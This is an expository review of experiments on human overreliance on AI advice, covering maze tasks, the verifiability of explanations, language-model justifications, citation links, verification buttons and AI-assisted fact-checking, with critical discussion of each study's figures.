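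## When checking costs less than solving the problem

Highlighting helped people compare SUVs partly because a second search took little effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested how much effort matters. They argue that people partly choose to over-rely on AI, trusting it when checking its answer seems like more work than it is worth.

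### Five experiments with mazes

Participants saw a maze with four exits and had to say which one they could reach from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people were in pilot studies (83.5%). Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

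The first experiment, with 340 people, varied the size of the maze. The rates below are converted from regression coefficients in an early version of the study, *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). The rates are for a typical person on a typical maze, so the raw averages may differ.

| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | Suggestion only | With highlighted route |
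| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy maze (10 × 10) | under 1% | under 1% |
| Medium maze (25 × 25) | 20% | 9% |
| Hard maze (50 × 50) | 67% | 27% |

Only the difference on hard mazes was clear. The highlighted route also raised accuracy on those mazes, which suggests that people were not simply rejecting more advice. However, the researchers had not planned that comparison and did not report underreliance.

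The second experiment recruited another 170 people and showed them the route in words ("left, left, up, right..."). On hard mazes, the odds of following a wrong suggestion were about five times as high with written directions as with highlighting. That implies a typical rate of about 65%, no better than with no explanation. Partial explanations, discussed earlier, gave people more work and less information, but the written and highlighted routes contained the same information. The result is therefore good evidence that extra work can do harm by itself. It would be stronger if the researchers had randomly assigned people to the two versions instead of recruiting the second group later.

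The third experiment tested 31 more people on hard mazes. For 16 of them, the highlighted route stopped when it hit a wall. For the other 15, it continued past the wall in blue, and nobody in this group followed a wrong suggestion. They made only about 45 decisions about wrong suggestions, so the true rate of following them could still be several percent. The blue line also marked the error, so people didn't have to find it themselves. A system that can tell when its own route crosses a wall could look for a better route instead. The result shows that people reject an answer when they can plainly see it is wrong, but few real systems could make errors that visible.

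In the fourth experiment, 114 people got a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each hard maze they solved correctly. The larger bonus cut the odds of overreliance by about 60%. Since the screen looked the same with both bonuses, this is the clearest evidence that people choose how carefully to check. The highlighted route cut the odds by about 90%, so making the check easier reduced overreliance more than raising the bonus did.

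The fifth experiment (76 people) measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation. They could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for doing it with an explanation as well. On medium mazes, they would give up about 25 credits for a highlighted route but only about 7 for written directions. In a separate comparison, they would give up about 27 credits for a highlighted route on medium mazes and 10 on easy ones. 100 credits were worth at most 10 cents, so these sums were very small.

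### Trust, check or solve

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe their model in words. People can trust the AI, check its answer or solve the problem alone, and they choose the option that offers the best return for the effort. A simple way to write this is:

Value of trusting = pR

Value of solving alone = qR − s

Value of checking = pR + (1 − p)(qR − s) − c

Here R is the reward for a right answer, p is the chance that the AI is right, and q is the chance that the person would be right alone. The effort of solving is s and the effort of checking is c, both in the same units as R. The third line assumes that a check always catches the AI's mistake if there is one, and that the person then solves the problem alone.

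In an invented example, a right answer pays 100 cents and the AI is right 80% of the time. On a hard maze, a person working alone would be right 90% of the time, but the effort would feel like losing 40 cents. Checking the AI's answer by following written directions would feel like losing 25 cents, and checking it by tracing a highlighted route would feel like losing 5 cents. On an easy maze, the person is always right, and solving and checking each feel like losing 5 cents.

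| Invented values, in cents | Trust the AI | Solve alone | Check the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard maze, written directions | **80** | 50 | 65 |
| Hard maze, highlighted route | 80 | 50 | **85** |
| Hard maze, written directions, double pay | 160 | 140 | **163** |
| Easy maze, highlighted route | 80 | **95** | 94 |

With written directions, the person trusts the AI and accepts all its mistakes. Either replacing the directions with a highlighted route or doubling the pay makes checking the best option. The person solves the easy maze alone, which would explain why highlighting made no difference there.

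Checking is better than trusting the AI when c is less than (1 − p)(qR − s), a limit of 10 cents on the hard maze. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the limit would fall to 2.5 cents, and the person would stop tracing even the highlighted route. A more accurate AI gives people less reason to check, so they would accept a larger share of its remaining mistakes.

The model's main weakness is that the researchers did not measure the effort of solving and checking separately from how people behaved. Before the maze experiments, they ran two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages of one or five paragraphs, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text as its explanation. None of the results came close to significance, and the researchers stopped both studies early. They suggest that highlighting saved little effort because five paragraphs are easy to skim. Many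 participants did say they had skimmed, but the researchers had expected the longer passages to be hard. Researchers could test the model more firmly by timing how long people take to solve and to check each kind of problem, then using those times to predict which explanations will help.

### Reasons that people can test

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld think it matters much less, for a single decision, whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached that answer.

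A maze is the ideal case, because finding a path through it takes a long search, but checking a proposed path only requires tracing it. Many mathematical puzzles are similar. Coloring a complicated map with three colors so that no neighbors match can be very hard, but anyone can check a finished map by looking at each border.

Even a poor AI can be useful if people can check it this easily. Fok and Weld imagine an image classifier that is right only 10% of the time but lets users see exactly when it is right. Someone who gets 80% of images right alone would reach 82% with its help, and someone who gets 50% right would reach 55%.

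Most explanations in this field instead list the features that influenced a prediction. An AI that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend might list age and earlier convictions. A judge can confirm both and still not know whether the prediction is right, because that also depends on events that have not happened yet.

The listed reasons may not be enough to check an AI's answer, even when the text contains the information needed. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The reviewer does praise the effects but goes on to call the film terrible. A user has to read the whole review to find this out, so the AI saves them no work.

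Sometimes a reason listed by an AI does expose a blunder, as when it diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. But the patient may still have cancer, so the doctor has to start again. Checking a maze path involves a milder form of this problem, since another path may reach the exit even if the suggested one goes through a wall.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the AI's explanations let people verify its answers in five of the tasks, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, the AI's answers and confidence scores were enough for this improvement without explanations.

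The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable, and the table contains no independent measure of verifiability. For example, they counted written reasons as verifiable for trivia questions but not for logic questions. They also give a highlighted answer in a trusted text as an example of a verifiable explanation, but that kind of explanation had no clear effect in the abandoned Wikipedia studies. An explanation may help only if people can verify it and using it is much quicker than solving the problem themselves.

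This could also explain a result that seems to contradict the maze experiments. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) found that feature-based explanations reduced overreliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones. Tracing a path stays fairly simple as a maze grows, but judging whether an AI weighed the right features takes knowledge of the problem, which people have less of when the decision is hard. Whether an explanation reduces overreliance would then depend on how much work it saves, and task difficulty is only a rough guide to that.

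Still, an explanation can help without proving anything. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared explanations that list features with explanations that show similar cases and the AI's predictions for them. The lists led to overreliance, while the examples reduced it. If similar cases come with the correct answers, they can show that the AI tends to get this kind of case wrong, even though they can't settle the present one.

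### Easy to read, persuasive and wrong

The hardest case for the cost-benefit model is a wrong answer with a short, clear and convincing explanation. The maze experiments never included one, because every wrong route visibly crossed a wall.

To cover this case, the model needs another term. Suppose checking catches only a share d of the AI's mistakes:

Value of checking = pR + d(1 − p)(qR − s) − c

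If reading the explanation for the invented hard maze costs 1 cent but catches only a fifth of the mistakes, checking is worth 81 cents and trusting is worth 80. So the person checks, but still accepts four out of five wrong answers. Someone who assumes the check catches everything will value it at 89 cents and feel much safer than they should. The original model can predict whether people will read an explanation, but not whether reading it will help.

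Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured that missing quantity, which they call error verifiability. They asked judges whether a language model's answer was right, first from the answer alone and then with the model's justification. Their score, v_bal, divides answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a judge can tell from the answer alone. It then averages the share of correct verdicts in each group after judges read the justification:

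v_bal = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

A score of 1 means judges always reach the correct verdict. Judges who accept every answer score 0.5, because they judge all the correct answers correctly and none of the incorrect ones.

Most of the judges were small language models, but 19 university students also judged answers to competition-style math problems. They were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. With about 150 judgments in each condition, a rough confidence interval for the effect of seeing the justification runs from 11 points worse to 6 points better. The students had passed a test to take part and judged the answers well without a justification, so they had little to gain from one. Zhu and colleagues do not report the students' results separately for right and wrong answers, so the justifications could have made students accept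 more mistakes, reject more right answers or neither.

The results from the language-model judges are more worrying. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, the judges rejected some wrong answers when they saw only the answer. After reading the justifications, they still rejected 84% of those from OLMo2-7B, a small model, but only 28% of those from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger one. The stronger model's justifications seem to have led the judges to reverse correct verdicts.

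Some of that drop may have occurred because the judges could write out their reasoning when they saw only the answer, but had to give an immediate verdict after reading the justification. Stronger models also tend to make their mistakes on harder questions, where being unable to write out the reasoning probably matters more. The language models' verdicts agreed only moderately with the students' (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement), so people might be harder or easier to persuade than the models were.

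### Rewriting the justification

Zhu and colleagues then had a language model rewrite justifications from three small models without changing the answers. Some rewrites changed only the style, while others added information about possible errors.

| Change in v_bal across the three models | Math problems | Factual questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simpler wording | −0.080 to +0.020 | −0.011 to +0.043 |
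| Numbered steps | −0.047 to +0.030 | −0.014 to +0.037 |
| Formal style | −0.040 to +0.028 | −0.011 to +0.029 |
| Doubts raised by comparison with other answers | +0.024 to +0.083 | −0.069 to +0.036 |
| Notes from a stronger model's fact-check | – | +0.026 to +0.086 |

Simpler wording did not reliably help, and on a set of grade-school math problems it lowered the score for all three models. This suggests that text that is easier to read is not always easier to check. But the result is not a fair test of the cost-benefit model, because language models don't get tired or bored and so don't benefit from having less work.

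The method that worked for math was to rewrite the justification to show where it disagreed with the model's other attempts at the same problem. Of one model's mistakes on the grade-school problems that judges could not detect from the answer alone, they caught 42% before the rewrite and 61% after it. The method did not work reliably on factual questions, perhaps because the rewriting model could not identify which of the conflicting claims was true.

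Factual justifications improved only when Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, checked each claim and the rewrite included its objections. Hedging the answers in which the model had low confidence did little, and usually worked no better than hedging every answer.

Both successful methods added evidence from outside the original justification. The comparison with other attempts is more practical than the fact-check, since it does not need a stronger model. The fact-check has the same limitation as the blue line in the maze, because anyone with access to a better model could ask that model the question directly. Zhu and colleagues did not test the rewrites on people, who might trust the added notes as readily as they trusted the original answer.

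## Source links, visible contradictions and verification buttons

Zhu and colleagues made justifications easier to judge by adding outside evidence. Many chatbots already offer such evidence as links to web pages. But people can easily ignore a link, and an unopened link may still make an answer look well researched. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether links help people catch errors or just reassure them.

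### Eight versions of an answer

The researchers registered their plan in advance and asked 308 Americans eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. One was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (the true share is about half). Each question came with a reply from "Theta", which the researchers described as a prototype similar to ChatGPT. They had prepared the replies beforehand with ChatGPT and taken the links from Perplexity.

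A reply could be right or wrong, and it came with or without a one-paragraph explanation and with or without three links. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once. They could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

In a pilot study, fewer than half of the people got any given question right, so most participants in the main study probably leaned toward the wrong answer before they read anything. They answered only once, after seeing Theta's reply, so the agreement rates below include people who would have given the same answer without it.

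| | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with Theta when it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Right answers overall | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Confidence when Theta was right (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Confidence when Theta was wrong (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |

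Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Without links, participants apparently found the arguments for true and false answers equally good, rating the justification in both at 5.5 out of 7.

Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002), although the rise for right answers was not significant by itself. This is better than a general increase in caution, which would have lowered agreement with right answers too. d′ calculated from the agreement rates rises from −0.33 for the answer alone to +0.15 with links. But 0.15 is still very low, and people with links got 52.6% of the questions right, where chance would give 50%.

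Chatbots usually explain their answers, so the most relevant comparison for everyday use is between an explanation alone and an explanation with links. In that comparison, links lowered agreement with wrong answers by 6 points instead of 10, which by a rough calculation is not quite statistically significant (p ≈ 0.07).

Showing links without an explanation led to the fewest mistakes when Theta was wrong. But Kim and colleagues warn that removing the explanation can backfire if the AI is much more accurate than its users. On their figures, links alone lead to more correct answers only if the AI is wrong more than 43% of the time. If Theta had been right 90% of the time, people would have got about 69% of the questions right with links alone and 74% with both links and an explanation. Someone who always copied Theta would have got 90%.

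### Did people open the links?

Participants opened at least one source link on only 26% of the questions that had them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one on every question that had them.

| Right answers | No links offered | Links offered, none opened | At least one link opened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When Theta was right | 72.7% | 74.8% | 81.7% |
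| When Theta was wrong | 19.5% | 24.2% | 37.0% |

When Theta was wrong, people opened a link in only a quarter of cases, but those cases account for a little over half of the improvement in accuracy. That calculation assumes that the people who opened links would otherwise have done no better than average. They may already have been more careful or better informed, in which case the links caused less of the improvement. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to open a link.

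The 5-point improvement among people who opened nothing is odd and could be due to chance. Or people without links may have gone with their gut, as several wrote in their comments, and on these questions most people's gut feeling favored the wrong answer.

When Theta was wrong, 63% of participants who opened a link still gave the wrong answer, even though the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. To check whether Brazil has two thirds of South America's people, for example, a reader has to find two numbers on a page of population figures and compare them. Participants received the same $3.75 whether or not they checked. On average, they spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.1 minutes when they didn't.

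People opened links much more often in an earlier, smaller study by Kim and colleagues, in which 16 people thought aloud on a video call as they used ChatGPT. They checked the sources 64% of the time, perhaps because a researcher was watching. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. One participant accepted its answer, then checked the sources, noticed the mistake and got the question right.

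### Answers that contradict themselves

Some errors were visible without opening a source link. ChatGPT had written an explanation for each of the 12 wrong answers in the experiment, and three of them contradicted the answer. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. According to another, skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs do, but it gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The third described the platypus as the only mammal that does not give birth to live young, then mentioned that echidnas don't either.

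People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanations were inconsistent, compared with 83.3% when they were consistent (p = 0.002). The rate was about 73% with no explanation, so a contradiction seems to have removed the explanation's added persuasiveness.

The evidence is limited because the contradictions arose by accident on three questions. People may have been less inclined to believe those three wrong answers even without the contradictions. A better test would add a contradictory sentence to an explanation for some participants and leave it out for others.

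Even if the whole difference was real, seven in ten people agreed with an answer that its own explanation disproved. They rated the justification at 5.1 out of 7. This counts against the view that people overrely on AI mainly because checking takes a lot of effort. Comparing 64% with 83% takes a second or two, but people have to think to do it.

Kim and colleagues suggest that software could automatically find and highlight contradictions. This might work well for errors that involve contradictions, since it would give users a specific reason for doubt. It would not help users catch the other nine wrong explanations in this experiment, and it might make them seem more reliable.

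### Citations that don't support the answer

The links in this experiment were good. AI systems also produce broken, irrelevant or invented links, which could reassure people without giving them anything to check.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI on nine topics, including gun control and vaccine schedules, and rated how accurate, complete and trustworthy the answers seemed. Some participants saw answers with reference links, and the researchers randomly varied whether those links were valid or invalid (for example, broken or invented).

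Links significantly increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them with a friend. Invalid links raised both about as much as valid ones. People who saw links clicked more and spent longer on the answers than people who saw plain AI answers, so some may well have tried links that didn't work. If so, too few did, or they minded too little, to lower the average ratings. Trust increased more among people without a college degree and those who had not worked in technology.

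Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found much the same with answers from a commercial chatbot. They showed people answers with zero, one or five citations, some of which were random. Citations increased trust even when they were random. Trust was lower among people who checked the citations, but this doesn't prove that checking reduced it, because participants chose whether to check, and those who already distrusted the answer had more reason to.

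These two experiments confirm half of the objection by showing that people can find a citation reassuring even when it supports nothing. They do not show that bad citations make people accept more false answers. Li and Aral kept the answer's text the same, so an answer with an invented reference could still be accurate, and trusting it would not be a mistake.

Measuring trust is also a poor substitute for measuring error detection here, as Kim and colleagues' results illustrate. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised people's average rating of its justification from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7. It also raised their confidence in their own final answers, yet agreement with Theta fell by 10 points. A study that measured only trust would have counted the links as a failure, even though they helped some people reject the wrong answer.

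The missing experiment would repeat Kim and colleagues' design with invalid links as a third condition. Invalid links would probably reassure people who never open them as much as valid links do. People who open them could not use them to find the right answer, but might take a dead link as a warning. In the think-aloud study, one participant became less confident after finding that some links did not open or led to nothing relevant.

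### A button for checking

Since most people don't open links, a chatbot could invite or require users to verify its answers. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested both approaches in a preregistered experiment with 477 people and an AI assistant that gave misinformation. One group had no verification feature, one saw only a cue to verify, one could choose to use the feature and one had to use it. The researchers also varied how conversational the assistant was.

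People trusted the more conversational assistant more. Using the verification feature made the false information seem less credible. The abstract does not report the size of this effect or how many false claims people believed, so using the feature could have lowered credibility a little while leaving most people convinced.

The assistant was there to spread misinformation, so lower credibility was bound to look like success. To find out whether the feature also makes people suspicious of true answers, researchers would have to include some.

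It is also unclear why a conversational style increases trust. In Liao and Sundar's earlier conference abstract, based on the same sample, the explanation is social presence, the sense that someone is there. In the later abstract, it is that the style keeps people from thinking of the assistant as a machine that can't make subjective judgments. Another experiment gives the effect some support. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" The warm style roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.03). It raised agreement with right answers by almost as much (p = 0.057), so it seems to have made people more likely to agree in general.

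### What makes people want to verify?

An optional feature will help only if something prompts people to use it. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (2026), Knor, Reiss and colleagues studied what leads people to verify AI answers, using a sample of 1,417 people in Germany. They ran a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several characteristics of an item to estimate how much each one affects people's choices. The items were AI answers to political questions about the 2024 European elections. The answers varied in topic, whether they were true, which sources they cited and whether they carried a disclaimer about verification, giving 108 possible combinations.

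Neither disclaimers nor cited sources made people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer. Their choices did depend on the answer's topic and whether it was true, and they were more likely to verify answers they already doubted. Citing a highly credible source made them less likely to verify, regardless of how much they trusted the source.

This last result could reflect good judgment, since checking is less necessary when a reputable newspaper really does report what the AI attributes to it. But an AI can also attribute a claim to a reputable source that never made it, and readers are then less likely to make the check that would expose the mistake.

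Knor and colleagues suggest that cues to verify may make people scrutinize answers less. The result for credible sources supports this, but the result for disclaimers shows only that disclaimers did not significantly increase verification. The study also measured intentions to verify, not actual checking.

### Checking at the wrong moments

Checking saves the most effort when people mainly check wrong answers. But when Theta gave no explanation, Kim and colleagues' participants opened links about as often for its right answers (28.2%) as for its wrong ones (27.9%).

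Yazan and colleagues found the same pattern when people were free to search however they liked. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. A button below the chatbot opened a Google search. A browser extension recorded the pages people visited, so the researchers didn't have to rely on self-reports.

Eighty-two people checked the chatbot on all six questions, visiting at least one page that was not an AI tool each time, while 63 never visited any. People who generally trusted chatbots were far less likely to check. Whether the chatbot was right or wrong had no detectable effect on checking (p = 0.92).

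This seems to conflict with the German study, in which an answer's truth did affect whether participants verified it. Perhaps they knew enough about the elections to find some false answers suspicious. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, and Yazan and colleagues chose questions with misleading search results, so in those studies a false answer could easily look more plausible than the truth.

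Only 1% of the non-AI pages that people visited were links from the chatbot's answers. Almost everyone who wanted to check did a new search instead. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment had been told not to search for themselves, so the 26% found there may overstate how often people would open links in ordinary use.

A fresh search has the advantage that the chatbot doesn't select the evidence, but visiting more ordinary web pages did not predict more accurate answers. This may be partly because the researchers designed the questions around conflicting sources. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress, but many pages about deadly animals name the mosquito, which was also the chatbot's wrong answer.

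Consulting another AI tool predicted higher accuracy, which the paper presents as one of its main findings. But the relationship was significant only when the first chatbot was right (p = 0.02), not when it was wrong (p = 0.33). This suggests that a second AI may reassure people about correct answers, but gives little reason to think it helps them catch errors.

Placing evidence next to an answer saves people from having to look for it, but they can still take it as reassurance. In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, Huang and Hong asked 15 people to judge ChatGPT's verdicts on 30 statements about Alzheimer's disease, first alone and then with ten Google results beside each one. Two of the verdicts were wrong. With the search results, people took twice as long and accepted 77% of the right verdicts, up from 70%. They also accepted an average of 1.47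 of the two wrong verdicts, up from 1.00 (p = 0.052).

The rise in overreliance could be chance, since there were so few people and only two errors. Everyone also saw the search results second, after already judging the same verdicts once. Still, participants who explored the links more deeply tended to be better at rejecting wrong verdicts than those who only skimmed the results.

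## Checking factual claims with AI explanations or retrieved evidence

Huang and Hong's participants saw search results only next to ChatGPT's verdicts, so their study could not show how well people judge claims from the evidence alone. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested AI explanations and evidence separately and together.

### Twenty claims and five kinds of help

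Eighty people recruited through Prolific each judged whether 20 claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool whoever checked them. One false claim was that Joe Torre, a former New York Yankees manager, ranks third in baseball history with 2,326 wins as a manager, when he actually ranks fifth.

The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 16:

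- One group saw only the claims.
- Another saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program rated most relevant, averaging 188 words each.
- A third saw a short paragraph in which ChatGPT, working from the same ten paragraphs, gave a verdict and its reasons.
- A fourth saw both the passages and ChatGPT's explanation, with citations connecting them.
- The last saw two paragraphs from ChatGPT, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

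The model was the summer 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. Its verdicts were right 78% of the time.

| | Claim only | Passages | AI explanation | Both | Two-sided arguments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers overall | 59% | 73% | 74% | about 77% | about 69% |
| When the AI's verdict was right | 61% | 79% | 87% | 87% | 73% |
| When the AI's verdict was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% | 43% | 56% |
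| Minutes per claim | – | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.7 | – |

The two approximate figures are estimates that combine the rates below them, using the AI's 78% accuracy.

### Quick and misleading, or slow and inconclusive

People with the AI's explanation were as accurate as people with the passages and took less than half the time, but they made different mistakes. When the AI was wrong, 65% of people with the explanation gave the same wrong answer. The explanation didn't cause all of these errors, because 51% of people who saw only the claim also gave that answer. The 14-point difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.10 by a rough two-sided test). The 19-point difference between people with the explanation and people with the passages is better supported (p ≈ 0.03).

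People who read the passages did little better than chance on the claims that the AI got wrong. The ten passages lacked some of the necessary evidence for 18.5% of all claims, and both ChatGPT and its human readers did worse on those. When evidence is missing, someone reading the passages has to guess, whereas an explanation can cover the gap with a fluent paragraph that points to one answer. But readers of the passages did not seem to know when they were guessing, since they were more confident in their wrong answers than people with explanations were.

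Si and colleagues conclude that reading the passages is still more reliable, especially when the stakes are high. Their overall figures don't show this, since the two groups made about the same number of mistakes. But the mistakes were spread more evenly across claims among people who read the passages, and concentrated where the AI was wrong among people who read the explanations. That could matter a great deal if thousands of people consult the same AI and end up with the same false belief.

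Whether explanations or retrieved passages lead to more right answers depends on how accurate the AI is. When the AI was right, people were right 8 percentage points more often with explanations than with passages, but when it was wrong, they were right 19 points less often. Explanations therefore lead to more right answers overall if the AI is right more than about 70% of the time. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the same rates would give 84% right answers with explanations and 78% with passages. This assumes that a better model's mistakes would be no more convincing, but the results of Zhu and colleagues give some reason to doubt that.

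### Why showing both didn't combine the benefits

People who saw both the AI explanation and the retrieved passages took slightly longer than people who saw only the passages, so they lost the explanation's main advantage, speed. When the AI was wrong, they also did worse than people who saw only the passages (43% against 54%).

The passages and the explanation were not independent, because ChatGPT had written the explanation from those same passages. If the search program missed a crucial sentence, it would be missing from both. Where ChatGPT misread the passages, people often did too. Even if people shown both had done as well as with the better of the two in every case, they would have got only about 80% of the claims right, compared with 73% from the passages alone.

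Having both the explanation and the retrieved passages also gave people more chances to misread something. One false claim was that the Bee Gees toured eleven times. ChatGPT correctly replied that the evidence did not support this, and listed nine tours. One participant looked through the passages, found only a couple of tours and judged the claim true anyway.

According to the paper's introduction, showing both the explanation and the retrieved passages significantly reduces overreliance, but in the paper's own test the improvement over the explanation alone was not significant (43% against 35%). There is also only weak evidence that adding an explanation to the passages does harm. On claims the AI got wrong, a rough confidence interval for the effect runs from 27 points worse to 5 points better. With only 16 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a modest overall benefit from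 showing both.

*Beyond Detection* (2025) found a similar conflict between an AI's explanations and fact-checks from the website Snopes. People did best with both when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, its explanations could undermine the Snopes fact-check beside them. Snopes was independent and correct in those cases, so shared evidence can't be the only reason that combining sources fails.

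### What two-sided arguments gain and lose

Compared with a single explanation, two-sided arguments raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% when the AI's verdict would have been wrong, and lowered it from 87% to 73% when it would have been right. Both changes were significant. Overall accuracy fell because the AI was usually right. On these figures, two-sided arguments improve overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time.

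People matched the AI's verdict less often with two-sided arguments than with a single explanation, but they were no better at telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Their d′, which measures this ability, was 0.76 with two-sided arguments, 0.74 with a single explanation and 0.91 with retrieved passages. The two-sided group never saw the AI's verdict, but d′ can still be calculated from how often their answers matched it.

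In about 42% of cases, people who saw arguments for both sides chose the side that seemed stronger. This approach failed when ChatGPT invented support for the false side, as when it repeated that Torre ranked third. In another 27% of cases, both arguments supported the same answer. For example, one false claim referred to the "only" verified original sled from the film *Citizen Kane*, but even ChatGPT's argument for it included the fact that there was more than one. Such agreement was a useful clue, but it appeared only because the model was bad at defending falsehoods. A stronger model might argue both sides well, making it harder for people to tell which is right.

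The previous experiment added an opposing argument and removed the verdict at the same time. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) kept the AI's answer on the screen. They gave high-school graduates eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek R1's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants knew some science but generally could not solve the problems, and had to say whether each answer was correct. Each condition had 25 participants.

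| | Answer only | Reasons for | Reasons for and against | Reasoning trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted right answers | 61% | 75% | 68% | 76% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 53% | 58% | 47% | 55% |
| Correct judgments | 54% | 58% | 60% | 60% |

The reasoning trace is the long working text the model produces before its answer. The rates for wrong answers are calculated from the other two rows.

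Adding reasons against the answer again made people accept fewer answers, both right and wrong. The break-even point was about 61%, almost the same as in the earlier experiment. Palod and colleagues report that only two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but people who saw the reasoning trace made just as many correct judgments. With about 200 judgments per condition, differences of a few points mean little.

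Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested a live debate instead of two fixed paragraphs. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides of claims about COVID-19 over three rounds, citing sources, and the 68 participants could question them. Accuracy rose from 63% before the debate to 70% after it. With a single AI adviser, which argued for a randomly chosen side, accuracy went from 61% to 60%.

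The single adviser's results resemble those of ChatGPT's explanations in 2023. Combining the paper's subgroups, people ended up right 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it argued against it. Debate therefore lowered accuracy by 14 points when the adviser was right and raised it by 33 when the adviser was wrong, a much better tradeoff than with the two fixed paragraphs. But the comparison favored debate by making the adviser wrong about half the time. If people responded the same way to an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time, they would do better with the adviser than with debate. Each session also took about 11 minutes, a long time for a single claim.

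### Explaining the verdict or explaining the doubt

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) compared giving people a verdict and evidence with and without an explanation, which Si and colleagues had not done. The experiment had 208 participants and used a newer model, Qwen2.5-14B. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints the experiment with its full materials.

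Participants saw eight claims from professional fact-checking sites, each with the AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. Half the verdicts were wrong by design. Participants could click to see two short pieces of evidence on the same screen, and had up to five minutes to choose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

One group also saw a verdict explanation, which gave reasons for the AI's answer. Another saw an uncertainty explanation, which listed phrases in the evidence that raised or lowered the AI's certainty. The control group saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage.

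For example, one claim was that a windmill might never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI labeled this false, with 31% certainty. According to the verdict explanation, the claim came from a quotation taken out of context, and a windmill on a good site could repay the energy in three years or less. According to the uncertainty explanation, the AI was less certain partly because "expended to" in the evidence matched "invested in building" in the claim.

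| | No explanation | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Helpfulness for judging the AI's reliability (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.88 | 3.80 |

Neither explanation significantly changed overreliance (p = 0.31), and d′ was about 1.0 in all three groups. People found both explanations more helpful than none for judging the AI's reliability. Some said they could spot errors in its logic, while others found the uncertainty explanations contradictory and confusing. The study did not test whether people understood the model better, for instance by asking them to predict its mistakes. If they did understand it better, that did not help them decide when to use its verdicts.

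The uncertainty explanations could not help people much in judging whether the AI was right, because the researchers chose claims so that the AI was wrong as often when its certainty was high as when it was low. People still used its verdict more often when certainty was high (63% against 47%). Some explanations also matched the certainty percentage poorly. For a claim about the calories in scones, all three points in the explanation were reasons for greater certainty, but the AI was only 35% certain.

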